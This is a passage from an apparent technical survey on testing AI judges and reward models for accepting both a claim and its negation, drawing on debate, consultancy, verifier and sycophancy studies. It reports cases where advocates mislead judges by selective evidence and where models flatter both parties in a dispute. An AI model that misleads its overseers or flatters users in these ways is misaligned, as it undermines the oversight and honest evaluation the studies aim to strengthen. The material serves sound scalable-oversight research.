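Yoon and colleagues also examined the internal workings of four of the open models to find the cause. People seem to handle negation by recalling the original fact and then using it to decide what to exclude. The models instead weakened the signal for the original answer and strengthened a favourite alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for capitals. When the original signal was strong, weakening it was not always enough. One attention head, a component that controls how much the model draws on earlier words, gave less attention under negation to the words that pointed to the answer. Its attention to them fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but from a similar level to only 17% when it failed. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) fits these findings.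 Most of the models it tested were nearly perfect on affirmative prompts and much worse on negated ones, though their internal scores consistently shifted in response to the negation.

These experiments tested how models answer questions, not how they score claims, so the 37% to 71% range doesn't estimate how often judges misread claim pairs. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is also a strange question, and a model may take it for a typo. A judge that reads "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" sees an ordinary sentence and only has to accept or reject it.

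Elfatairy and colleagues ran a test closer to scoring, but with images. They asked vision-language models "is the bench wooden?" and "is the bench non-wooden?" about the same image. A model that reads the question properly should always change its answer. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the items, while the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only 40.7% and mostly repeated its first answer. All eight judges in the study agreed less with human raters when the researchers worded negative requirements as negations.

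A tester can check for misreading by first running the claims without arguments. If the scorer accepts both "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" and "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime", persuasion is not the cause. The tester can also reword the negation without "not", for example as "2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite" or "2⁶⁷ − 1 has a divisor other than 1 and itself". If the scorer then stops accepting both claims, it was probably misreading the negation. Misreading is still a fault worth correcting, and training may help. Yoon and colleagues trained one model on negated questions from a single source, and the share of its answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85% on questions from the other five sources.

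*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that reward models gave higher scores to words with pleasant associations. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, so this was partly the right behaviour, but the result suggests that a reward model could score "the bridge is safe" above "the bridge is unsafe" on tone alone. This is one reason to make the negative sentence true in about half of the labelled pairs. Otherwise, a scorer that prefers positive sentences would seem to prefer true ones.

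### Separating contradiction from noise

Many judges give different verdicts when they see the same input twice. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with the model version fixed and the randomness setting at zero. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the prompts. On the other ten prompts, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found more instability. On a rerun, 21.2% of the outcomes for single prompts changed, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models it compared were almost evenly matched, which probably made the verdicts less stable than usual. A test of claim pairs depends on individual verdicts, which can be unstable even when the overall score is steady.

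To see how noise affects the counts, suppose a judge accepts a claim in a fraction p of sessions and its negation in a fraction q. If the sessions are independent, then in a single run of the pair the judge accepts both with probability pq and rejects both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q).

A judge that tosses a coin in every session has p = q = 0.5, so it accepts both claims in 25% of runs and rejects both in another 25%. A tester who ran each pair once would report 25% double acceptance, though the judge favours neither claim. A judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 accepts both in 72% of runs and rejects both in only 2%. This contradiction is stable and would persist over repeated runs.

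With ten runs per claim, a tester can decide in advance what counts as a stable double acceptance, for instance that the scorer accepts each claim in at least eight runs. The results table can then show the figure for stable double acceptances beside the single-run figure. If the judge returns probabilities, the tester can find unstable pairs by looking for claims with probabilities near one half. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one grading model five times over the same items, and verdicts changed only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of one half. When the same study repeated runs with another judge, it bypassed stored responses. Testers who forget to do this may read the same saved verdict ten times and conclude that the judge is stable.

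Testers should calculate the margin of error from the number of pairs, not the number of runs, so 200 pairs with ten runs each still count as 200. They also should not pool runs from different judges or advocates. *The Stability Trap* (2026) calculated stability separately for each of 16 combinations of four judges and four answer-writing systems, because pooling would have mixed differences between those systems with the judges' instability.

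### Controls for wording, order and style

The scorer should give the same verdict when a claim is reworded without changing its meaning. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates paraphrases and format changes, which should not affect a judge's score, and rewrites that reverse the correct label, which should. The label-reversing rewrites are needed because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass every paraphrase and format test. *LGMT* (2026) derives 20 types of rewording from the rules of formal logic, and found that six language models were often inconsistent across logically equivalent versions. Such rules are safer than free paraphrasing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that a paraphrase or even a misspelling can accidentally change the meaning, in which case a changed verdict may be right.

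Order matters most when a judge compares two answers side by side. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts didn't match. Across 1,120 pairs, the mismatch rate was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B, both small models that newer ones have overtaken. Some of that must be noise, because the count includes any mismatch. In a claim-pair test the judge never sees the two claims together, but order can still affect its verdicts. The argument may come before or after the claim, and the instructions may offer "accept or reject" or "reject or accept". Testers can use each order in half of the sessions, with the same half for both claims in a pair.

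A judge that may answer only "true" or "false" has to guess when the evidence is too thin, and its guesses will add to the double acceptances. Offering "insufficient evidence" as a verdict helps, but *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges under-use such verdicts even when their instructions allow them.

A judge may favour an argument because it is longer or more confident. To limit the effect of length, testers can set the same maximum for both sides and publish the actual lengths. This is fairer than requiring 300 words from each side. The best argument that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, for example, is a single multiplication, and padding it to 300 words might obscure it. Testers can also add a dummy condition, in which each claim comes with a fluent but irrelevant passage about as long as the real argument. If the dummy text raises acceptance as much as the real arguments do, the scorer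 is responding to the presence of text rather than its content.

Two arguments of the same length may differ in honesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes an audit that could help detect this. In a simulated trial, a model checks a prosecutor's arguments for one named technique at a time, using a written definition. Misrepresentation, for example, covers misstating a particular item of evidence. It excludes inventing an item, which counts separately as false information, and drawing an aggressive conclusion from accurately stated evidence. Running such an audit on both sides would show whether one side's advocates had lied more.

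### A worked case: testing answer checkers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied metamorphic testing to programs that check maths answers against stored ones. Xin altered 4,990 stored answers in 43 ways, some of which kept the answer's meaning and some of which changed it. A checker was certainly wrong if it rejected an answer whose meaning was unchanged, such as a fraction with a full stop added after it, or accepted one whose meaning had changed, such as a number increased by one. Nobody had to label anything, because the right verdict followed from the alteration.

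The study collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, two of which were different configurations of one library, math-verify. Before scoring, Xin listed the forms of answer each checker is claimed to handle, and then counted failures only on those. For example, Xin did not penalize a checker for failing to read an answer inside a box if that form was not on its list.

Acceptance of the meaning-preserving variants ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The four rates cover somewhat different sets of variants because the checkers come with different guarantees, but the two configurations of math-verify gave different verdicts on half of the variants. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in math-verify's default configuration. For example, it accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

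The meaning-changing variants exposed a subtler fault in one checker, which allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate on these variants was 16%, which reflects this size threshold rather than occasional mistakes. When the correct answer is 10,000, the checker endorses both "the answer is 10,000" and "the answer is 10,001", which are contraries.

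Xin also separated rejections from crashes. The checker with the tolerance fault crashed or otherwise returned no verdict on 12.7% of the meaning-preserving variants, and was right about all the others. If Xin had counted crashes as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have seemed to reject them all correctly. Ray (2026) reports such a case in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, where a tool that validates structured data accepted none of the deliberately faulty inputs, but only because it had not checked the meaning of any of them.

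In a claim-pair test, the tester should likewise record "no verdict" rather than "rejected" when a judge's reply is cut off or the judge refuses to discuss a topic. Otherwise, a judge that often refuses would rarely accept both claims in a pair and would look trustworthy. Testers should also break the results down by type of claim, as Xin did by type of answer, because a modest average failure rate can hide a type of claim on which the scorer always fails.

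Xin trained no models, so the study does not show how much these errors harm training. Unlike a test that uses claim pairs, the method also needs stored answers known to be right.

### How hard the advocates try

At the lowest level of advocate strength, the scorer receives only the claim. At the next level, it receives the first argument a language model writes when told to be persuasive.

The third rung is best of n, where the advocate writes n arguments and submits only the one that scores highest. This is a much stronger test than a single attempt. If each argument for a false claim has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of 16 is accepted is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. The gain is usually smaller in practice because one model's attempts resemble one another. Part of the gain is also luck, because when a judge is noisy, the highest of 16 scores is likely to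 have been raised by random variation. Scoring the winning argument again in fresh sessions removes that part.

The top level is an advocate trained against the scorer by reinforcement learning. It can find weaknesses that no one thought to put in an instruction. The final test should use new claims, because the advocate may otherwise have learned only which sentences work for the claims it practised on.

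On every rung, both sides must get the same effort, a condition that Barstad left as an exercise. A weak case on one side can hide a contradiction that a stronger case would have revealed. Unequal effort also distorts the results when the answers are known. If the advocate for the true claim gets 16 attempts and the advocate for the false claim gets one, the scorer will seem to favour truth when the difference comes only from the extra attempts.

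Even with identical instructions, a model may argue better for the side it already believes, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found. It may also refuse to argue for some false claims, and testers should report these refusals. It helps to use several advocate models and assign each one to sides at random. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used this design in legal cases. If arguments made no difference to the judge, each advocate would win about half of its cases, so a model that wins far more must be persuading the judge with something other than the merits. However, this measure would miss the influence of two equally persuasive advocates, because each would also win about half of its cases and the judge would look immune to both.

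Testers can give the advocates for both claims the same model, instructions, sources, tools, number of attempts, amount of training and access to the scorer's ratings. The arguments still won't be equally good, and they aren't meant to be. The advocate for the true claim often has better material, such as Cole's factors, and a good scorer should respond to that. Testers need to publish all of these conditions, because a result like "the judge accepted both claims in 3% of pairs" could come from a sound judge under heavy attack or a weak one that nobody tried to fool.

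### What a result table should contain

The table below shows invented results for one judge on 204 pairs. The judge never gave two usable verdicts for four of them. The answer was known for 50 of the other 200.

| Advocate | Attempts per side | Both accepted (95% interval) | Neither accepted | One accepted | No verdict | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 (3–10%) | 30 | 158 | 4 | 82% | 10% |
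| Prompted | 1 | 30 (11–21%) | 20 | 150 | 4 | 88% | 16% |
| Best of n | 16 | 58 (23–36%) | 8 | 134 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| Trained | not run | – | – | – | – | – | – |

From the first row to the second, t and f both rise by six points, so a single argument made this judge more willing to accept true and false claims alike. With 16 attempts, false claims gain 18 points and true ones only four, so the truth advantage falls from 72 points to 58. This drop matters to a developer who plans to train a model against the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) models verifier errors as multiplying the training signal by the difference between the two acceptance rates. Printing the empty last row shows readers that nobody has tried the strongest attack.

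These are Wilson intervals, the kind Xin used, which work well even when a count is close to zero. If this judge had accepted both claims in none of the 200 pairs, the interval's upper limit would have been 1.9%. With only 20 pairs, it would have been 16%.

Notes to the table should give the source of the claims, the exact version of the scorer and its instructions, the cut-off for acceptance, the number of runs and the rule for combining them, how many pairs the checkers threw out and why, and the results for reworded claims. The pairs belong in an appendix, so that readers can check whether two claims the scorer accepted really contradict each other.

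## Do judges accept contradictory claims when nobody is trying to persuade them?

Judges contradict themselves even when nobody is trying to persuade them, and how often depends heavily on their instructions. The most direct evidence is the two-question test that Allen and colleagues ran on six language models. With plain instructions, the models both verified and refuted between 3.5% and 20% of the answers, depending on the model and the questions. When told to look for evidence on one side only, they did so for up to 62% of the answers.

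### Verifying and refuting the same answer

Logicians call a statement a glut if it counts as both true and false, and a gap if it counts as neither. Paraconsistent logics allow gluts, so a contradiction about one drug does not imply every other statement. Allen and colleagues wanted to use a language model as the source of facts for such a logic. They call their two-question method bilateral evaluation.

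The May 2025 experiment used 400 items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each question came with a proposed answer, which was right half the time. The wrong science answers were GPQA's own wrong options, and a language model wrote the wrong factual ones. The judge saw no argument for or against the answer. It gave three verdicts on each side, and the majority verdict counted, which removes some of the noise.

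The two claims are "this answer is correct" and "this answer is not correct", but the second sentence never appears. The judge reads the same question and answer in both sessions and only its task changes, so it can't accept both claims by overlooking a "not". One weakness of the design is that the plain instructions ask whether the answer "can be refuted". A model might take that to mean that somebody could raise a fair objection to the answer, which is weaker than saying it is false.

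The experiment uses three sets of instructions. The plain set contains only the two questions. The stepwise set has the judge reason first, and makes that reasoning one-sided. In the verifying session, the judge should look for positive evidence rather than faults, and in the refuting session it should build "an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect". The third set adds worked examples to the stepwise one. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge both verified and refuted under the first two sets.

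| Judge | Science, plain | Science, stepwise | Factual, plain | Factual, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11.0 | 53.0 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.0 | 37.0 | 8.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.2 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 50.2 | 5.8 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.2 | 55.5 | 14.5 | 62.0 |

The stepwise instructions more than doubled the rate for every judge on both sets of questions. With the worked examples added, the rates were between 13% and 51%.

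A judge that argues for one side before ruling is trying to persuade itself, so only the plain columns show what happens when nobody is persuading. The average glut rate there was 11% for the science answers and 8% for the factual ones. In the longer journal version, published in 2026, Allen and colleagues attribute gluts to contradictions in what the model knows, which no rewording of the claim could resolve. That explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's results, because its glut rate rose from 8% to 50% on the same 400 science answers when only the instructions changed. Some of the plain gluts may reflect conflicting knowledge, but most of the stepwise ones seem to result from telling the judge to argue.

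The instructions also explain why contradictions were more common than gaps overall. Under plain instructions the order was the other way round, with gaps for 14% of the science answers and 29% of the factual ones, averaged over the six judges. (These averages come from the study's per-model tables, which differ somewhat from its summary table.)

The arithmetic for claim pairs gives a minimum error rate for each judge. With plain instructions on the factual questions, GPT-4o endorsed both claims (a glut) for 5.8% of answers and neither claim (a gap) for 20.2%. It therefore endorsed an average of 0.856 claims per pair, of which at least 0.058 per pair, or 7% of its endorsements, were wrong. With stepwise instructions, it produced gluts for 56% of answers and no gaps, so at least 36% of its endorsements were wrong.

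The 7% is far below GPT-4o's real error rate. Allen and colleagues used macro F1 to grade the one-sided verdicts, in which the judge either verified an answer or refuted it, but not both. Macro F1 averages a judge's performance on right and wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a coin toss scores about 0.5. GPT-4o's one-sided verdicts on the factual questions scored only 0.67 under plain instructions. Most of its mistakes were on answers where it had not contradicted itself.

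Gluts and gaps give some indication of where a judge is weak. Allen and colleagues compared the one-sided verdicts with those from asking once whether each answer was true. Discarding the gluts and gaps raised macro F1 by 0.06 on average but left 46% of the answers without a verdict. The gain suggests that judges contradict themselves, or abstain, more often on items they would have got wrong. GPT-4o mini was an exception on the science questions, where its one-sided verdicts scored lower than its ordinary ones under all three sets of instructions. Under the stepwise set, nearly all its one-sided verdicts were refutations (42% of the answers, compared with 2% verified), although half of the answers were right.

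The judges also differed by model family. Under stepwise instructions on the factual questions, the two GPT models averaged 59% gluts and almost no gaps, while the two Claude models averaged 20% gluts and 30% gaps. The comparison by subject is much less reliable. Gluts made up 64% of results for video games and 36% for history, but the reported rates are consistent with samples of only 11 and 14 questions.

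### What the 92 gluts were

The journal version adds a demonstration on medication safety. The program starts with 28 general rules and 200 facts, such as "Valium is a benzodiazepine". Some of the rules are deliberately false, including one that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program applies the rules to the facts, derives 712 more statements, including "Valium is not addictive", and asks GPT-4o whether it can verify each one and whether it can refute it. At the end, the program reports 92 gluts and two gaps.

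The program derived the statement that Valium is not addictive from a planted rule, while GPT-4o refuted the statement and declined to verify it. The contradiction was therefore between the rules and the judge, and the figure of 92 does not count times a judge accepted both sides. The same is true of the study's simplest example, in which a user asserts that Socrates is a pig, the model refutes this, and the program records a glut.

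The largest group, 25 of the 92, consisted of opioids that the rules implied were non-addictive. Another 15 were antipsychotics that the rules implied had no effect on metabolism, and 11 were beta-blockers that they implied were safe for people with asthma. These gluts reflect well on GPT-4o as a judge, since it rejected false statements that followed correctly from false rules, but they don't measure its double acceptance rate. The drugs are also well documented, so claims about them are easier to judge than a graduate-level physics answer.

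One of the two gaps was also reasonable. GPT-4o neither verified nor refuted the statement that aspirin is safe for the heart. Low doses protect some patients and cause bleeding in others, so the statement has no clear negation unless it specifies a dose and a patient.

### Answers that nobody can grade yet

Forecasts suit this kind of test because the correct answers are not yet known. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4, long since superseded, predicted that sports records would both improve and worsen over the years. A record can only improve, so at least one of those forecasts had to be wrong. They also found that an AI judge assigned bail to a defendant only after they added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

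The first contradiction follows from the definition of a record, while the second depends on a legal norm that a worse criminal history should not help a defendant. Nearly everyone accepts that norm, but somebody who rejected it could defend both bail decisions without contradicting themselves. A claim and its negation contradict each other without any such norm, which makes them attractive for testing.

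For forecasts of a claim and its negation, Paleka and colleagues derived the betting measure given earlier, and their derivation has a consequence for how to read a violation. A forecaster that gives a claim 0.7 and its negation 0.6 has in effect given the claim two probabilities, 0.7 directly and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by way of the negation. The formula for the violation is then exactly the one for a forecaster that gives 0.7 and 0.4 to the same claim in two different wordings. In both cases the consistent probability p lies between the two, at the average of their log-odds:

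log(p / (1 − p)) = ½ [ log(0.7 / 0.3) + log(0.4 / 0.6) ],

which gives the same 0.555 to which the bettor moved the claim's price.

On this measure, a forecaster that believes contradictory things looks the same as one whose answers change with any rewording. Testers can tell them apart by also asking about the claim in two affirmative wordings. If those two answers are as inconsistent with each other as the answers to the claim and its negation, negation isn't the problem. If they agree and only the answer to the negated version is inconsistent with them, the forecaster is probably misreading the negation or leaning towards "yes".

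That last fault, leaning towards "yes", is the most likely to matter for a scorer. It pushes the sum of the two probabilities above one, so both claims can pass a cut-off of one half. A forecaster that leans towards "no" can break the sum rule by just as much, but it never accepts both claims. Reports of forecasters' consistency should therefore give the direction of the violation as well as its size.

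### Two sides of one quarrel

Another kind of static test has a model take sides in a personal dispute. *ELEPHANT* (2025) is a benchmark for what it calls social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. In one part, the model is given the same moral conflict from each side in separate conversations. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives an example in which the user got angry with their mother for going out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner, and asks whether that was wrong. In the other conversation, the user is the mother. The model fails if it tells both of them that they did nothing wrong.

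According to that 2026 study, favouring both users "requires inconsistent moral judgments". Whether it does depends on which verdicts the model can give. The question comes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. There, "not the asshole" means that the other party is at fault, and there are separate verdicts for cases where nobody or everybody is. If the model is choosing from the full list, telling both sides "not the asshole" is a contradiction, because it makes the mother at fault in one conversation and blameless in the other.

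If the model may only say whether the user was in the wrong, it can clear both parties to a dispute without contradicting itself. An angry teenager and a mother who wanted an evening off may both have behaved acceptably. When human readers have agreed that somebody was at fault, clearing both parties means disagreeing with the readers about one of them, but that is an error measured against human judgments rather than a contradiction between the model's verdicts.

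The two conversations may also contain different facts. People leave things out when they describe their own quarrels, and a judge who hears only one account can reasonably side with the person giving it. The cleanest test would use the same neutral account in both conversations and change only which party the user claims to be. The model would say each time whether the mother was in the wrong, and it would contradict itself if it called her blameless in one conversation and at fault in the other.

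This version also avoids part of the difficulty with value judgements. Even if "the mother was in the wrong" is neither true nor false, a model is not applying any standard if its verdict on her depends on who is asking.

An advantage of the two-sided test is that a model can be as kind as it likes to both parties and still pass, so long as its kindness does not change the verdict. The benchmark's other scores look at one reply at a time and flag features such as acknowledging the user's feelings or hedging criticism. *FIGS* (2026), a later benchmark of sycophancy in longer conversations, argues that such scores penalize warmth. It found that GPT-5.6 Luna replies written to be cold passed all three single-reply scores, while most failed its own test of appropriate sympathy.

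Disputes like these still involve mild persuasion, however. Someone asking "was I wrong?" usually hopes to hear "no" and words the question in a way that makes that answer easy to give. The test therefore falls somewhere between one that uses bare claims and one that uses argued ones.

### Verdicts that flip and preferences that run in circles

Many judges compare two answers and name the better one, rather than accepting or rejecting a single answer. Feng and colleagues, whose figures on answer order came up earlier, built a larger test called Sage on the same principle. They took 650 questions with six answers each and had thirteen language models compare all 15 pairs of answers for each question in both orders, for a total of 19,500 verdicts per judge. In the easy version, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash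 and were much closer in quality.

| Judge | Pairs with mismatched verdicts, easy | Pairs with mismatched verdicts, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% |

(The study's abstract has both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 inconsistent in "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases. That fits Gemini, but not the 44% in the detailed results for GPT-5-Chat.)

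The human row comes from 20 graduate students working on 50 questions. Different students judged the two orders, so their figure mixes the effect of order with disagreement between people. It is still a useful comparison for the models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was more consistent than the students on both versions.

The hard version resembles training more closely, because in both the judge has to choose between many answers from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat were inconsistent roughly three times as often in the hard version as in the easy one. All these judges are at least about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

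Feng and colleagues also looked for circular preferences, in which a judge puts A above B, B above C and C above A. They counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed 4.08 changes per question on the hard version. Most of these come from the order effect, because each mismatched pair needs at least one change and 25% of the 15 pairs, or 3.75, were mismatched. For GPT-5-Chat, mismatched pairs account for about 6.5 of the 6.7 changes. Very few circular preferences remain once the mismatched pairs are repaired in the most favourable way.

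*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports circles more prominently. It measures how often a judge's comparisons within a set of four or five answers contradict one another. This happened with Llama 3.1 70B in 7% of the sets of four and 15% of the sets of five, and with GPT-4o in 12% and 24%. The rate is higher for sets of five partly because each contains ten groups of three answers that could produce a contradiction, while a set of four contains only four.

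Most of these failures involved ties. The judge rated A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. This is inconsistent if a tie means the answers are exactly equal, but it can be reasonable if a tie means the difference was too small to detect. Someone lifting three parcels may notice no difference between the first and second or between the second and third, and still feel that the first is heavier than the third. Wang and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, so some ties reflect order effects rather than a judgment that the answers were equal.

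The other fault Wang and colleagues measured is closer to double acceptance. They had each judge score answers separately from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The two methods conflicted on 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28% for GPT-4o. Part of this comes from the coarse scale, since two answers can both deserve a 4 although one is slightly better, and they counted that as a conflict. But Feng and colleagues also found a large gap between the two methods, with GPT-5-Chat's separate scores matching its comparisons on 78% of the easy material and only 42% of the hard. So a model's good results in one format are poor evidence of how it will behave in the other.

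Both groups made judges more consistent. Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced mismatches by 16%. They took this as a sign that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next. Combining the verdicts of several different models also helped a little. Having several copies of one model discuss the answers before judging made the verdicts less consistent in three of four comparisons.

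Wang and colleagues got larger gains by adding up the probabilities behind a judge's verdicts in both orders before picking a winner. This cut Llama 3.1 70B's coherence failures on sets of five from 15.2% to 4.4%, but agreement with the human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

When Feng and colleagues compared their thirteen models, the more consistent ones also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlations between inconsistency and error rate on two benchmarks with answer keys were between 0.79 and 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the models ranged from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlations may partly reflect general ability. Consistency may be a decent way to choose between judges, but making a given judge more consistent may still do little for its accuracy.

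None of this measures whether a judge accepts both a claim and its negation. Flips come closest, because a judge that prefers A in one session and B in another can't be right both times. But these verdicts are about which answer is better, and both answers may be true or both false. A judge that prefers "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" to "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime", whichever comes first, is wrong even though it shows no flip or circle. Another judge might reliably prefer the true sentence but give it 8 out of 10 and the false one 7, so a system with a pass mark of 5 would accept both.

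A reward model that scores each answer separately would pass both of these checks automatically. Its preference can't change with the order of the answers, because they aren't presented together, and it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because numerical scores always form a ranking. It could still give high scores to contradictory claims, but none of the studies above reports a double acceptance rate for a reward model with a numerical score. Their judges and forecasters were nearly all language models giving verdicts, grades or probabilities. Feng and colleagues did use one reward model, but only to measure how much the six answers differed in quality.

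## How easily can an advocate get a judge to accept either side?

An advocate could often get the judges of 2024 to accept either side. One judge agreed with a lone advocate in 72% of sessions, although the advocate argued for the wrong answer in half of them. The judge must therefore have accepted both answers to at least 44% of the questions. Newer judges do better in some tests, but in an October 2026 study, a group of them accepted both a right and a wrong answer to the same question about 40% of the time when each answer came with a short explanation.

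Both double acceptance rates come from the arithmetic of claim pairs, because researchers usually publish t and f, or an average of them, rather than D. Since t + f = 1 + D − N and N can't be negative,

t + f − 1 ≤ D ≤ f.

If an advocate argues each side equally often, the judge's overall agreement rate is the average of t and f. An agreement rate of 72% means that t + f = 1.44, so D is at least 0.44.

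A judge can contradict itself often and still favour the truth. If it accepts the true claim in 95% of pairs (t) and the false claim in 50% (f), its truth advantage is 45 points, yet it accepts both claims in at least 45% of pairs.

### The pixel game

The idea that an advocate can mislead a judge without stating anything false goes back at least to an experiment with handwritten digits in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two players see a digit, but the judge, a small image classifier, does not. Each player announces a digit, one of them correctly. They then take turns revealing single pixels, up to a total of four or six. The player whose announced digit gets the higher score from the judge wins.

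The players can't lie about a pixel, but they can choose which pixels to reveal. Suppose the digit is a 4 with an open top. A lone player arguing for a 9 could reveal pixels from the upright stroke and the crossbar, which would fit a 9 equally well, and avoid showing the area across the top, where a 9 would have ink and this digit has none. The same player could argue for a 4 by revealing the two tips at the top.

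The rules made this easier because players could reveal only pixels with ink, so nobody could point to the gap at the top of the 4. Irving and colleagues noticed the effect in their results. Most successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. If players had been allowed to reveal blank pixels, an honest player could have refuted an 8 by showing one where an 8 needs ink.

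The number of possible selections also helps the advocate, since a digit with 100 inked pixels contains about 1.2 billion sets of six. The judge had trained on randomly chosen pixels, so its training included no selections made to mislead it.

Irving and colleagues played the game with two players, so their results don't measure how often a lone player could support both labels. They do give a starting point. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and a wrong one 40.6% of the time. A lone honest player could match the first figure by revealing pixels at random, and a lone liar content with any wrong digit could match the second. These minimum values of t and f add up to exactly one, so if either player gains anything by choosing the pixels, the judge must accept both a right and a wrong label for some images. (With an honest opponent revealing half of the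 six pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time.)

Irving and colleagues compare training a single advocate to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that can be checked quickly. Cole's factors are such a certificate, and no such factors exist for a prime. The comparison assumes that no false claim can pass the check. This assumption fails for the pixel judge, because six pixels of a 4 can look like part of a 9.

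### Consultancies in 2024

Three groups tested lone advocates with language models in 2024. The models are now out of date, but the experiments closely resemble the claim-pair test because the groups assigned the advocate to both sides.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran every question twice, with the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, arguing once for the right answer and once for a wrong one. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were four models of equal or lesser ability, and each could question the consultant before deciding.

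This design tested both members of each pair, but Kenton and colleagues summarized the results as accuracy. Accuracy equals ½ + (t − f)/2, so it depends only on the truth advantage, t − f. A judge with t = 90% and f = 50% is 70% accurate, and so is one with t = 50% and f = 10%. But the first judge accepts both claims in at least 40% of pairs, while the second does so in at most 10%.

A lone advocate can still make judges less accurate. On the questions about images, judges did significantly worse with a consultant than when they answered alone. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between consultants limited to one round and those given three.

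Kenton and colleagues also looked at the sessions in which the consultant happened to argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. These sessions are closer to ordinary use, because a model normally argues for the answer it would choose. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong, so their truth advantage was small. However, the right and wrong choices came from different questions, so this result doesn't give a double acceptance rate.

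The figure of 72% comes from Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their questions were about short stories that the advocates could read and the judge could not, except through verified quotations. In one sample transcript the question is why a family is travelling together. One advocate answers that they want to colonize new planets, and quotes a woman planning a community with many children. The other answers that they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Both quotations are really in the story. Like the players in the pixel game, these advocates mislead by selection. (The transcript is from a debate, but each advocate wrote its opening speech without seeing the other's.)

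Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Before any special training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, so its double acceptance rate was at least 44%. They report that the judge in an earlier paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by Khan and colleagues, agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Khan and colleagues also assigned consultants to both sides, so their judge must have accepted both answers to more than 80% of the questions.

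To get a less gullible judge, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on the verdicts of human judges. They then tested it with a consultant that had learned from transcripts of other advocates but had not yet trained against this judge. The fine-tuned judge agreed with the consultant only 36% of the time, and its accuracy in consultancies was 68%. These two figures are enough to find t and f:

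t = agreement + accuracy − ½ = 0.36 + 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.54

f = agreement − accuracy + ½ = 0.36 − 0.68 + 0.50 = 0.18

The truth advantage is 36 points, and the judge accepted both answers to at most 18% of the questions. But it rejected both answers to at least 28%, because t + f is only 0.72. Fine-tuning had overcorrected the judge's tendency to accept too many answers. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the consultant's speeches were unfamiliar to the judge, which had been trained on speeches by people and GPT-4 Turbo.

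The 68% is an average over several versions of the consultant, some of which had trained against the judge, so t and f are approximate. Accuracy showed no clear trend across those versions, so the error is probably small.

The average also combines different results for easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues counted a question as easy if their debate model chose the right answer itself before it was trained against the judge, as it did for 66% of all questions. The judge was 73.5% accurate on the easy questions and 56.7% accurate on the hard ones, so its truth advantage fell from 47 points to 13.

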